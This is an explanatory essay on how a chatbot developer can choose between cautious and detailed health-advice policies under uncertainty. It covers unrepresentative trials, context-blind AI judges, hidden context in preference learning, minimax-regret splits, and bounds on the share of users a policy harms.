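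Context-blind scoring can also distort the figures that go into the bounds. In the earlier case, where detailed answers harm vulnerable users, B succeeds for 10% of them and 90% of the others, so its true mean is 82%. A judge that scored every answer as if for a typical user might record a 90% success rate for both groups. The trial would then show 90% for B against 70% for A, and the developer would calculate its ranges from a lead of 20 points instead of the true 12. The calculation would not reveal the mistake, but the developer could check for it by adding realistic user profiles to a sample of the scored answers and having the judge score them again.

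### When users describe themselves

Real users often say something about themselves, which might let the model give a safer answer. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose the facts using two rankings of 14 kinds of information. Ten professionals per theme ranked the kinds by how much they matter for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

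When the question included five facts, the context-aware score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the context-blind score. For clients of medium vulnerability, the context-aware score barely improved. The researchers' choice of ranking made no significant difference because the two rankings were largely similar. For the health themes, an average of 4.5 of the top five items were the same.

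The users' ranking shows what people say they would disclose, and they may disclose less in practice. Bean and colleagues examined 30 conversations from their trial and found that 16 began with a message that left out information needed to identify the condition. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. These users were acting out a case they had in front of them, so it isn't clear whether people with real symptoms would say more or less.

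### How far to trust the two-point drop

Kempermann and colleagues call their study exploratory. They did not check the AI judge, o3, against human experts, and they warn that the size of the drop depends on the judge, its instructions and the scale. They are more confident in the direction, partly because it was the same for three models in two domains. They regard this consistency as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable, but it is weak evidence because the same judge produced all six results. If o3 tends to mark down any answer once it reads that the user is poor, ill and alone, it would do so in all six cases.

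Three profiles per level and theme are not a representative sample of vulnerable people. The professionals also began by describing the risks that unsafe advice would pose to the client, so the profiles may be unusually well suited to revealing danger. The study covered single questions, not longer conversations or chatbots with a memory.

The study's biggest gap for the hypothetical developer is that it did not compare policies. It suggests that general answers are less safe for vulnerable users than they look, but not that a referral would be safer. A judge who knew a client could not afford a doctor might also give the referral a low score. If the developer rescored only its detailed answers, it would bias the comparison towards policy A.

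Other benchmarks of user-specific safety mostly suggest the same conclusion. *PSG-Agent* (2025) introduced tests in which the same request can be safe or unsafe depending on the user's profile. *SafeCRS* (2026) argues that models are usually trained and tested as if safety were the same for everyone, although a horror film that suits most people may be a bad recommendation for someone with a history of trauma.

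The largest of these tests, in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used 5,181 scenarios with questions about 584 real images. Each scenario had a user profile that the evaluators could see but the model could not. In one, a user asks about a dessert that contains nuts, and a normal answer would be dangerous for someone with a nut allergy. Eight models answered directly between 86% and 99% of the time, although they could have asked for more information. None averaged more than 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any of the 12 domains. All eight did substantially better when they were given the profiles.

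The scores are low partly because one of the five criteria is whether the advice fits the particular user, and a model can hardly do well on that without information about the user. Every profile was also high-risk by design, so the results do not show how often ordinary users would get unsafe advice. The improvement is more informative, because it suggests that the models could often have given safer answers with more information. The hypothetical developer could add a third policy to its trial, in which the model asks the user a question before giving advice.

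More context can also make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tests chatbots that draw on memories of a user's life, and describes how these memories can lead a model to mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one. An AI judge given the same background might make the same mistake. A developer that adopts context-aware scoring should therefore include some harmful requests with innocent-looking profiles in its tests.

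### Raters whose preferences differ

Developers also learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer then trains its chatbot to produce the kind of answer that raters pick. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer first trains a *reward model* to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips this step and trains the chatbot on the choices themselves. With either method, developers commonly pool all raters' choices without using any information about who made them.

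This causes a problem that trials do not have. A trial measures how each participant fares, so its average is right even if nobody knows who the participants are. A comparison shows only which answer a rater prefers. Suppose 90% of raters find a detailed answer slightly more valuable than a referral, by 1 point on some scale of benefit, but it is worse for the vulnerable 10%. The table shows two possibilities.

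| | Mild harm | Severe harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of B over A for 90% of raters | +1 | +1 |
| Benefit of B over A for 10% of raters | −5 | −20 |
| Average benefit of B over A | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Share of raters who pick B | 90% | 90% |

The raters make the same choices in both cases, but B is better for the average user in one case and A is better in the other. Collecting more choices would therefore not show which is better for the average user.

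Real raters are inconsistent and waver most when two answers are nearly equal, so how often a single rater picks B indicates how strongly that rater prefers it. But once the developer pools everybody's choices, it cannot tell a population of mildly undecided people from a mixture of people with strong and opposite views. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that if there are at least two types of user, no method can reliably recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from anonymous comparisons. The proof covers any model in which the chance of picking an answer varies continuously with how much better it is.

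What the usual methods do learn was worked out earlier by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that influences raters' choices but is absent from the training data *hidden context*. The rater's identity is one example. They prove that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from the theory of voting. The Borda count of an answer a is

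BC(a) = (1 / n) × Σ p(a, b)

where n is the number of possible answers, p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to b, and the sum runs over every answer b. In other words, an answer scores well if it usually wins against the alternatives, and it makes little difference by how much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Leaving the grants out spares these users a small inconvenience, but low-income students may then miss information they need to afford college. Mentioning the grants is better on average, but the chatbot learns to leave them out because most of the feedback is against mentioning them.

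The Borda count agrees with average benefit if raters' disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer, as they would if everyone had the same underlying view and made random errors. The health example violates this condition because the disagreement comes from one group and is only about detailed answers.

### The choice of alternatives can change the ranking

The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer includes in its comparisons. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three answers.

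| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average of the three and answer 3 has the lowest. DPO ranks answer 2 above answer 1 if answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers in the data, but below answer 1 if answer 3 makes up 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they analyzed 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option could change for 136. Many of the questions are presumably about politics, so the figures may be different for health advice. A developer can run the same check on its own data by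 changing the mix of alternatives and training again. If the ranking changes, the raters probably disagree in a way that the training ignores.

Pooling can also favor answers that no one strongly prefers. In another of the paper's examples, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average benefit. A health chatbot trained this way might give moderately detailed answers with a few warnings, which would be too vague for most users and still too risky for vulnerable ones.

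### Averages and other ways of combining preferences

If one policy has to serve everybody, the developer must combine the benefits to different types of user. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only an *affine* combination gives a well-defined answer. An affine combination multiplies each type's benefit by a fixed weight, adds up the results and perhaps adds a constant. The average is the special case in which each type's weight is its share of the users.

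Choices reveal only the differences between the values a user gets from each answer. Adding 10 to the value that one type of user gets from every answer would not change that type's choices, so the developer cannot tell whether to add it. This does not affect a ranking by weighted sum, because the sum rises by the same amount for every answer, but it can change the ranking under other rules. Suppose the developer wants to choose the answer that is best for whichever type is worse off. Type 1 gets 1 from A and 2 from B, and type 2 gets 2 from A and 0 from B. The worse-off type gets 1 under A and 0 under B, so A wins. But if type 2's values are really 12 and 10, which predict the same choices, the worse-off type gets 1 under A and 2 under B, so B wins.

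This result doesn't rule out the maximin criterion described earlier, which compares the possible cases a planner might face, not the users within one case. It also doesn't apply to a trial that measures outcomes on a common scale, such as whether a user needed emergency care. The result allows the developer to give vulnerable users extra weight, but to do so the developer has to know which preferences belong to whom. Shirali and colleagues say that the choice of weights is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to favor disadvantaged people.

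### What the developer can learn about its raters

If the developer knows which pairs of choices came from the same person, it can estimate how much raters differ in their preferences between two answers, even if it knows nothing else about them. Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct DPO. The correction brings DPO's result closer to the policy with the highest average benefit but does not guarantee that policy.

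A developer can find the best policy for the average user if every type of user chooses between the answers in every pair. But if there are more than three types, any method that trains the chatbot directly on these choices and reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The developer can instead train a separate reward model for each type and average the models' scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

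The test of the direct method used Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model, and three simulated types of user who preferred answers of different lengths. Agreement with the true average preference rose modestly, from 67.4% to 71.7%. Unlike these simulated users, real users disagree about more than length.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to detect hidden context when the developer knows nothing about its raters. A normal reward model gives each answer a single score, but theirs give a range of possible scores, with a probability for each. A wide range suggests that raters disagree about the answer for reasons missing from the data. The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. One version of their method explained 89% of the variation in scores when trained only on the helpfulness choices and 77% when trained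 only on the harmlessness choices, but 53% when trained on both. The drop shows that something important is missing from the data but doesn't identify it. In this case it was the raters' instructions, and in the hypothetical developer's case it might be the raters' health.

Recording raters' identities is not enough either. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies systems that know which user made each choice and learn separate preferences for each user. Kang proves that these systems learn efficiently only if users' preferences are diverse in ways that can change which answer is best. A developer could record the identity of every rater on a panel of healthy young adults and still learn very little about which answers would be best for people with kidney disease.

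## Choose a decision criterion and compute the policy

Better recruitment and scoring make the trial's figures more trustworthy, but they seldom leave only one possible case, so the developer still needs a decision criterion. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) discusses maximin, minimax regret and a third criterion, maximizing expected welfare. Each can lead to a different policy.

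### One decision under three criteria

Suppose the developer can recognize vulnerable users at deployment, and they make up 10% of users. The trial has already shown that other users should get B, so the developer only has to decide about the vulnerable ones. For simplicity, suppose only the two cases in the earlier table are possible: either detailed answers harm vulnerable users, or referrals fail them. The figures below are population means.

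| Policy for vulnerable users | Detailed answers harm them | Referrals fail them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B for all of them | 82% | 82% |
| A for all of them (cautious rule) | 88% | 79% |
| B for one third, A for two thirds | 86% | 80% |

A developer that maximizes *expected welfare* assigns a probability to each case and chooses the policy with the highest average across the cases. Let p be the probability that detailed answers harm vulnerable users. Moving all of them from B to A gains 6 points if that is true and loses 3 if it is not, so the expected gain is 6p − 3(1 − p), which is positive if p is above one third. This criterion has the advantage of taking account of how likely each case is. If clinical studies gave the developer good reason to think that harm was 95% likely, it would be odd to ignore them. But the probability may be little more than a guess, and raising it from 30% to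 40% changes the policy from giving detailed answers to every vulnerable user to giving them to none.

A developer that uses maximin looks only at the lowest figure in each row and chooses B for everyone, which yields 82% in both cases. No other policy guarantees as much, so maximin makes most sense for a developer that has to guarantee a minimum. This pessimistic criterion leads to detailed answers for vulnerable users because the trial measured the average under B for everyone, whereas nobody has tried the cautious rule. The choice also depends on whose worst outcome counts. If the developer applied maximin to the vulnerable users alone, it would give half of them A and half B. Their success rate would be 40% in both cases, compared with a worst case of 25% if all of them got A and 10% if all of them got B.

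Under minimax regret, the developer compares each figure with the best one in its column. The cautious rule loses nothing if detailed answers are harmful and 3 points if referrals fail. Giving B to everyone loses 6 points if detailed answers are harmful and nothing if referrals fail. Giving B to one third of vulnerable users loses 2 points in either case, and every other policy could lose more. This criterion best suits a developer who can't defend any particular probabilities but wants to come close to the best policy whichever case is true. It gives the same answer for vulnerable users alone as for the whole user base, because the other users get B under every policy and their outcomes cancel.

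### How to derive the split

In Manski's formula for the split, M(B) is B's largest possible advantage over A, and M(A) is A's largest possible advantage over B. (Earlier, both symbols stood for the trial's averages.) A share d of users gets B, and the rest get A. If B is better, the developer loses welfare on the users who get A, so its largest possible regret is (1 − d) × M(B). If A is better, it loses welfare on the users who get B, so its largest possible regret is d × M(A).

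Raising d reduces the first of these regrets and increases the second. The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible when they are equal:

(1 − d) × M(B) = d × M(A)

Solving for d gives

d = M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)]

and the largest regret is then

M(A) × M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)]

In the example above, M(A) = 6 and M(B) = 3, so one third of vulnerable users get B and the largest regret is 2 points.

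If either policy could be the better one, M(A) and M(B) are both positive and the formula gives a split. Manski compares this to an investor who spreads money over several assets to avoid losing everything on one. Giving everyone the same policy is the best choice in some cases and the worst in the others. A split always gives some users the worse policy, but it avoids the larger loss from giving that policy to everyone.

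The formula uses only the two ends of the range, so its result does not depend on how plausible those ends are or on what lies between them. A split can at most halve the largest regret of the better uniform policy, and it achieves the full halving only if M(A) and M(B) are equal.

### Three cases

The table applies the formula to three versions of the hypothetical developer's decision. All the regrets are in percentage points of the population mean.

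| Case | M(A) | M(B) | Who gets B | Largest regret with this policy | Largest regret without splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Attributes visible at deployment | 10 | 10 | All other users, half of vulnerable users | 5 | 10 |
| (b) Attributes not visible, representative trial | 0 | 12 | Everyone | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Attributes not visible, vulnerable 15% missing from the trial | 4.8 | 25.2 | 84% of users | 4.0 | 4.8 |

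**(a) Attributes visible.** Beyond the two example cases above, the trial results are compatible with any success rate from 0 to 100% for vulnerable users under either policy. Either policy could be better for them by 100 points, so the developer should give A to half of them and B to the other half. Because they are 10% of users, giving them all the worse policy could lower the population mean by up to 10 points, and the split reduces this to 5. The population mean would then be between 77% and 87%. Regret among the vulnerable users themselves (their *group regret*) could still be as high as 50 points, because half of them might get a policy that never works for them when the other always would.

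**(b) Attributes not visible, representative trial.** As explained earlier, B for everyone beats A and every split, so it has no regret. An even split would have a regret of 6 points. Regret compares a policy only with others that the developer could adopt. The cautious rule, which might have reached 92%, is not one of these because this developer cannot tell who is vulnerable.

Sampling error alone is not a reason to split either. *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (Manski 2019) reports that in common trial designs, choosing the treatment with the better average comes close to minimizing the largest regret. Medical researchers more often recommend keeping the existing treatment unless the new one is better by a statistically significant amount. They commonly design trials to allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. Manski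 and the economist Aleksey Tetenov consider this unsatisfactory and recommend weighing both kinds of error by how likely they are and how much harm each would do. So if B had led by 3 points in a small representative trial, the developer should usually have adopted it even if the lead was not statistically significant.

**(c) Vulnerable users missing from the trial.** The effect of moving everyone from A to B lies between −4.8 and +25.2 points. Under the formula, the developer gives B to 25.2 / (4.8 + 25.2) = 84% of users and A to the other 16%. If B is better by 25.2 points, this split does 4.0 points worse than giving everyone B. If A is better by 4.8 points, it does 4.0 points worse than giving everyone A.

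Splitting helps much less than in case (a). Using B for everyone could lose at most 4.8 points, so the split improves the worst case by less than one point. If the true effect is in the middle of the range, at +10.2 points, the split does 1.6 points worse than using B for everyone.

So far, every percentage point has counted equally. A developer that minds a fall from 60% to 50% more than a fall from 90% to 80% could measure welfare by the logarithm of the population mean. Manski's formula for this version assigns B to 82% of users, so the result is not very sensitive to the choice of welfare measure.

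Maximin is more sensitive to how the developer measures outcomes. If everyone missing from the trial did badly, the population mean would be 59.5% under A and 69.7% under B, so B has the better worst case. But a developer already using A might instead consider the worst possible change from switching. B could make things 4.8 points worse, so this developer would keep A and might miss a gain of 25.2 points. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, develop methods for both worst-case welfare and worst-case improvement. A developer using maximin should specify which one it means.

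### When the trial has sampling error

The three cases treat the trial's averages as exact. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies the harder problem of choosing a rule before the results are in. The rule sets the share of people who will get the new policy for each possible trial result. The paper assumes that the trial's errors are normally distributed, and finds difficulties with all the usual ways of narrowing down the choice of rule.

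Discarding dominated rules doesn't help, because every rule is *admissible*, meaning that no other rule dominates it. Even an absurd rule, such as adopting B only when it does very badly in the trial, is admissible. In some situations, even an enormous trial could not show whether A or B is better. Replacing a rule with one that gives B to more people on average then improves outcomes if B is better and worsens them if A is better, and the trial's results would look the same either way. The replacement can therefore dominate only if it gives B to the same share of people as the original rule, on average over the possible results, in every situation of this kind. With normally distributed errors, only the original rule itself does that.

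This is consistent with the earlier finding that A for everyone is dominated in the example. The averages there were exact, which ruled out any case that did not match them. With normally distributed errors, no trial result completely rules out any case.

Maximin can lead the developer to keep its existing policy whatever the trial finds. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that this happens when the worst case for the existing policy is one in which the new policy would be no better. This condition always holds if the developer measures improvement over the existing policy, because keeping that policy always scores zero and any new policy could score below zero. A developer committed to this version of maximin would have no reason to run a trial.

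Under minimax regret, the trial's results do matter. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, give the simplest version of the rule. Suppose the trial yields an estimate m of the new policy's effect, with standard error σ, and the developer knows that the true effect is within k of whatever an unlimited trial would find. If k is at most about 1.25σ, the developer should give everyone the new policy if m is positive and nobody if it is negative. If k is larger, the share who get the new policy is

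(m + k\*) / (2k\*)

or 0 or 1 if this falls outside that range. Here k\* is a number smaller than k, the positive solution of

k\* = k × [1 − 2Φ(−k\* / σ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In a large trial, k\* is almost the same as k.

In case (c), m is 10.2 points and k is 15. If the trial had 1,000 users under each policy, σ would be about 1.6 points and the formula would again assign B to 84% of users. With 20 users under each policy, σ would be about 11.4 points and k\* about 6.4, so everyone would get B.

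A noisier trial leads to a more decisive policy because the rule minimizes regret averaged over all the results the trial might have produced. When results are very noisy, chance already strongly influences which policy the developer adopts, and this has the same effect as a deliberate split. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) proves a more general version of this result. But a developer that has already seen its results may find the argument unconvincing, because by then chance has determined a single policy for everyone.

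### Choosing among equally good splits

When k is large enough relative to σ, infinitely many rules minimize the largest regret. One alternative to the formula above uses a normal curve to set the share of users who get B. In case (c), with 1,000 users under each policy, that share is 81%, compared with 84% under the formula. Both rules have their largest regret when an unlimited trial would find no difference between the policies, and both then give B to half of users on average. They can therefore give different shares for the same trial result and still have the same largest regret.

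Among rules that minimize the largest regret, Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend Qiu and Stoye's formula because it splits people between the two policies over the narrowest range of trial results. They compare only rules that use a single weighted total of the trial's estimates, treat the two policies symmetrically, and give the new policy to more people as its estimated lead grows, with one further condition on the rule's shape. The formula never splits people when the estimated range of effects lies entirely on one side of zero.

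The normal-curve rule always splits users between A and B. If the estimate in case (c) were 20 points, the estimated range would be +5 to +35 and B would look better throughout, but the rule would still give A to about 5% of users. It is hard to think of a good reason to do this. Montiel Olea and colleagues justify their choice by ranking the developer's aims, with minimizing the largest regret first and avoiding the inconvenience of splitting second.

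If the averages are exact, there is only one minimax-regret split, so the developer does not have to choose among equally good ones. A developer with a large trial can also put the estimated ends of the range directly into M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)]. In an earlier version of their paper, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2024) tested this shortcut for a policymaker who has to extrapolate from other countries' results, and it came close to minimizing the largest regret.

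Qiu and Stoye apply their formula to a Colombian college subsidy that requires a minimum score on a measure of ability, asking whether the government should raise the minimum by 38 points. The data show the subsidy's effect only for students right at the current minimum, so they assume that the effect changes gradually with the score. They estimate that raising the minimum would lose about $6,400 per affected student. Under their strictest assumption about how gradual the change is, this estimate could be off by about $4,100, and the formula's policy is to leave the minimum unchanged. Under their loosest assumption, it could be off by about $12,200, and the policy is to raise the minimum with 24% probability. They concede that they chose the assumptions somewhat arbitrarily and that the application takes "some leaps of faith". A chatbot developer would have the same difficulty deciding how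 much the users missing from its trial might differ from those in it.

### Equal chances and equal treatment

Manski says that nobody objects when investors or firms diversify, but that proposing to diversify how people are treated is controversial. Many think a planner should treat equals equally, whatever the consequences. Splitting users between policies conflicts with this principle because two users can get different responses even though the developer knows of no difference between them.

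Manski replies that the split treats users in the group equally before the random assignment, because they all have the same chance of getting each policy. It does not treat them equally afterwards, when some have A and others have B.

This shows that a split need not be discriminatory, but it won't satisfy someone who cares about what people actually receive. The weight this objection deserves depends partly on how much the split reduces the largest regret. In case (a), the split halves it, from 10 points to 5. In case (c), the split reduces it by less than one point, and a developer could reasonably decide that this is not worth giving users different health advice at random.

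Splitting also creates practical problems for a chatbot. If the developer randomizes each message separately, the same person might get a referral in the morning and a detailed answer in the afternoon. The developer should therefore assign each account to one policy, though users with a second account could still get around this. But splitting also gives the developer a randomized comparison of the policies, which it can learn from and use to revise the shares later.

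### Why not use probabilities?

Bayesians hold that a decision maker should express uncertainty as probabilities and maximize expected welfare. In case (c), a developer that did so would be willing to give some users A only if it expected B to be no better on average. If it thought only the two ends of the range were possible, it would have to assign a probability of at least 84% to the end at which A is better. If it considered every value in the range equally likely, it would expect B to be better by 10.2 points and would give B to everyone.

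The 84% figure arises because a minimax-regret rule is the best reply to an imaginary opponent who chooses the probabilities that make the decision hardest. Qiu and Stoye describe finding such rules by solving this game. A Bayesian can fairly ask why the developer should act on those probabilities when it doesn't believe them.

Manski answers that he studies decisions for which no single set of probabilities is credible. The trial in case (c) contains no information about the people it excluded, so two sensible analysts could assign them very different success rates. Each would then confidently recommend a policy based on an assumption that neither could check. This is a good reason not to invent probabilities, but it does not justify ignoring evidence about them.

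A developer with some evidence can combine the two approaches. Manski describes criteria for planners who can state only a lower and an upper limit for each probability, including one that minimizes the largest expected regret within those limits. In the two-case example, the cautious rule, A, is better if the probability of harm is more than one third. If the developer thinks this probability is between 20% and 50%, the criterion still gives B to one third of vulnerable users. If the developer can establish that it is at least 40%, the criterion gives all of them A. The developer therefore needs only enough evidence to show whether the probability is above or below one third, not a precise estimate.

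Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, propose a different compromise. They average over uncertainty about quantities that more data of the same kind could determine, and consider the worst case for the rest.

Using probabilities doesn't always rule out a split. A developer that cares more about losses than about equal gains may diversify for the same reason as a cautious investor. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) finds that a decision maker who considers a set of probability distributions may do best by randomizing. It also finds that the best plan before seeing the data often differs from the best choice afterwards, so the developer should decide which of the two to optimize.

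### How an extra option can change the ranking

Another weakness of minimax regret, which Montiel Olea and colleagues note, is that its ranking of two policies can depend on what other policies are available. Suppose the developer is unwilling to split and is considering a third policy, C, under which the chatbot asks users about their health and then gives an even more detailed answer. The figures for C are invented.

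| Policy | Detailed answers harm the vulnerable | Referrals fail the vulnerable | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious rule | 88% | 79% | 3 | 8 |
| B for everyone | 82% | 82% | 6 | 6 |
| C for everyone | 80% | 87% | | 8 |

Without C, the developer should adopt the cautious rule. With C available, it should switch to B for everyone, even though it does not adopt C and has learned nothing new about the other two policies. Expected welfare and maximin avoid this problem, because they score each policy on its own outcomes. (Maximin violates a different principle, *independence*, under which mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is better.)

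A defender of minimax regret could say that C is relevant because it shows that 87% is achievable if referrals fail vulnerable users, so the cautious rule's 79% falls further short of the best achievable result than the developer thought. This is a reasonable reply if C is a real alternative, but not if somebody at the company can change the result by adding a policy nobody intends to use. The developer should therefore settle its list of policies before computing any regrets, and check whether removing a losing policy would change the choice.

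For the same reason, it should not compare regrets from different lists. If the developer in case (c) could recognize the vulnerable 15%, it would give B to half of them and to everyone else, and its largest regret would be 7.5 points instead of 4.0. The regret would be larger only because the developer would now be comparing itself with one that knew the best policy for each group, not because recognizing them had made it worse off.

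### If the developer cannot split

Some developers will not be able to randomize, or will have to publish one rule that applies to everyone. Manski makes a similar distinction between a health agency, which can divide a population between treatments, and a doctor, who has to choose one treatment for each patient.

With two policies, the largest regret from giving everyone B is M(A), and the largest regret from giving everyone A is M(B). The developer should therefore choose B if M(B) is larger than M(A), which is equivalent to the midpoint of the range of effects being above zero. In case (c), everyone gets B, and the largest regret is 4.8 points.

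In case (a) the developer would still give other users B, but both policies for vulnerable users have a largest regret of 10 points, so the developer can't choose between them using only the trial and this criterion. Giving everyone B has the advantage of a known average, 82%. But if the developer has evidence that only the two cases in the first table are realistic, the cautious rule is better, with a largest regret of 3 points instead of 6.

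A developer could also draw lots once for the whole user base, with an 84% chance of B for everyone in case (c). This treats all users alike, and its expected regret is at most 4.0 points. But the draw could leave everyone with A when B is better by 25.2 points. Splitting users avoids a loss of that size, so a single draw gives up the main benefit of diversifying.

Ruling out explicit randomization is also not enough, because a rule can use irrelevant details of the data to the same effect, as Montiel Olea and colleagues point out. For instance, it could adopt B depending on a late decimal place in the trial's result. They see little value in such rules. A simple cutoff, such as adopting B if the middle of the estimated range is above zero, is easier to explain and defend.

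An intermediate policy may sometimes be a better substitute. Manski studied doctors who must choose a drug dose when trials have tested only a few doses. If both the benefits and the side effects increase with the dose, minimax regret sometimes leads to a dose that no trial tested. The hypothetical developer could similarly consider a short answer with a referral. But the developer would need to believe that more detail increases both the benefit and the harm for every user, and a half-detailed answer might omit the one fact a user needs.

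A developer that publishes a single rule should also publish how much uncertainty the rule can tolerate. Montiel Olea and colleagues calculate a *breakdown point*, the largest amount of unresolved uncertainty at which giving everyone the new policy, B, still minimizes the maximum regret. In a very large trial where B leads by 12 points, B for everyone is best if no more than 10.7% of users are missing, the same limit as before. With only 100 users under each policy, the limit would be about 11.2%. Above the limit, the developer can still give everyone B, but it should say that it chose not to split users between the policies and report the largest regret that could result.

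## Test the chosen policy for harm to subgroups

With a representative trial and no way to tell users apart, choosing B for everyone has no regret. But vulnerable users are only 10% of the population, so B could do them serious harm and still have the higher average success rate. The trial's results are consistent with A working for every vulnerable user and B working for none. In that case, the other users would succeed 66.7% of the time under A and 91.1% under B. For every 100 users, switching from A to B would produce 22 more good outcomes among the others and 10 fewer among the vulnerable, a net gain of 12 that matches B's 12-point lead in the trial.

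That case is extreme, but a milder version is plausible, because there is evidence that general advice is less safe for vulnerable people than it looks. So before releasing B, the developer should work out how badly a small group could fare under it and decide how much that matters.

### Regret within each group

A group's regret is how many percentage points lower its success rate is than under the policy that is best for that group. Suppose a randomly chosen share d of all users gets B and the rest get A. If A works for every vulnerable user and B for none, the vulnerable group's regret is 100d points. In the opposite case, it is 100(1 − d) points. The other users always do better under B, by at most 24.4 points, so their regret is at most 24.4(1 − d) points. The largest possible group regret is therefore smallest when d is one half.

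| Share of users who get B | Population mean | Population regret | Largest group regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 82% | 0 | 100 |
| 90% | 80.8% | 1.2 | 90 |
| 75% | 79% | 3 | 75 |
| 50% | 76% | 6 | 50 |
| 0% | 70% | 12 | 100 |

In every possible case, the even split produces 6 fewer good outcomes per 100 users than B for everyone, but the effect on each group depends on the case. If A is right for all the vulnerable users, the split produces 5 more good outcomes among them and 11 fewer among the others. If B is right for all the vulnerable users, the split produces 5 fewer among them and 1 fewer among the others. A developer that adopts the split to protect vulnerable users might therefore harm mainly them.

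Maximin doesn't help here because it ranks every split equally. The trial results are also consistent with vulnerable users doing badly under both policies, so their worst possible success rate is 0% under every split. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, point out that maximin fails in this way whenever the worst outcome could occur under either treatment. They then consider a planner who cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median or the tenth percentile, instead of the mean. If this planner has only a limited sample from each treatment, minimax regret doesn't rank the rules either, because every rule, even one that ignores the data, has the largest possible regret. The hypothetical trial is large enough to reveal the quantiles, but using the tenth percentile to protect people who do badly wouldn't help choose between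 the policies, because it is a bad outcome under both.

### Whose regret should count

The argument for population regret is that it counts everyone's outcome equally. Users who did not know whether they were vulnerable would presumably prefer an 82% chance of a good outcome to a 76% chance.

Minimizing group regret also makes little use of a trial's results. Suppose B had succeeded for 89% of users and A for only 11%. A could still work for all of the vulnerable 10% and B for none of them. To minimize that group's regret, the developer would still have to split users evenly, and the mean success rate would fall from 89% to 50%. The same calculation applies to any other group of the same size, such as people born on the 2nd, 4th or 6th of a month, who could in theory all do badly under B. A developer that wanted to minimize regret for every small group it could name would nearly always end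 up with an even split, so it needs a reason for singling out a group.

Good outcomes for healthy users do not compensate a user with kidney disease for a bad one. The users who are harmed may also have the fewest alternatives, and they would be harmed every time they used the chatbot. Similarly, Kallus (2022) argues in *What's the Harm?* that an average effect of zero in a product test does not show that a change is harmless.

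This is an ethical disagreement that no trial can settle. But the developer can express it as a number and check whether the number matters. Let each vulnerable user's outcome count w times as much as anyone else's. In the worst case for vulnerable users, the advantage of B over A is then

22 − 10w

points. As long as w is below 2.2, B for everyone is the best policy the developer can adopt in every case consistent with the trial. Above 2.2, A could be better, and the minimax-regret formula gives B to 80% of users if w is 3, to 65% if it is 5, and to 57% if it is 10. The share approaches one half as w grows.

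So a developer that thinks a vulnerable user's outcome matters twice as much as another user's can adopt B without resolving the disagreement further. The limit rises from 2.2 to 3 if only the two cases used in earlier sections are possible (detailed answers harm vulnerable users, or referrals fail them).

### The share of people a policy harms

B may help some users and harm others who look identical. Even a trial that recorded every attribute could not show which users were helped and which were harmed, because each user experiences only one policy.

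The two averages still limit the percentage of users who would do well under A but badly under B, which we call h. Since 70% do well under A, 70 − h do well under both. Since 82% do well under B, 82 − (70 − h), or 12 + h, do well only under B. The remaining 18 − h do badly under both, so h cannot exceed 18.

| Outcome under A | Outcome under B | Percentage of users | If h is 0 | If h is 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
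| Good | Good | 70 − h | 70 | 52 |
| Bad | Good (B helps) | 12 + h | 12 | 30 |
| Good | Bad (B harms) | h | 0 | 18 |
| Bad | Bad | 18 − h | 18 | 0 |

No percentage can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 18. Moving everyone from A to B therefore harms between 0% and 18% of users and helps between 12% and 30%. The share helped is always 12 points larger than the share harmed, so the averages can't show whether B harms nobody or nearly one user in five.

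Attributes narrow this range. Kallus derives the tightest possible limits for a trial that records them:

lowest share harmed = E[ max{0, E[y(A) | x] − E[y(B) | x]} ]

highest share harmed = E[ min{E[y(A) | x], 1 − E[y(B) | x]} ]

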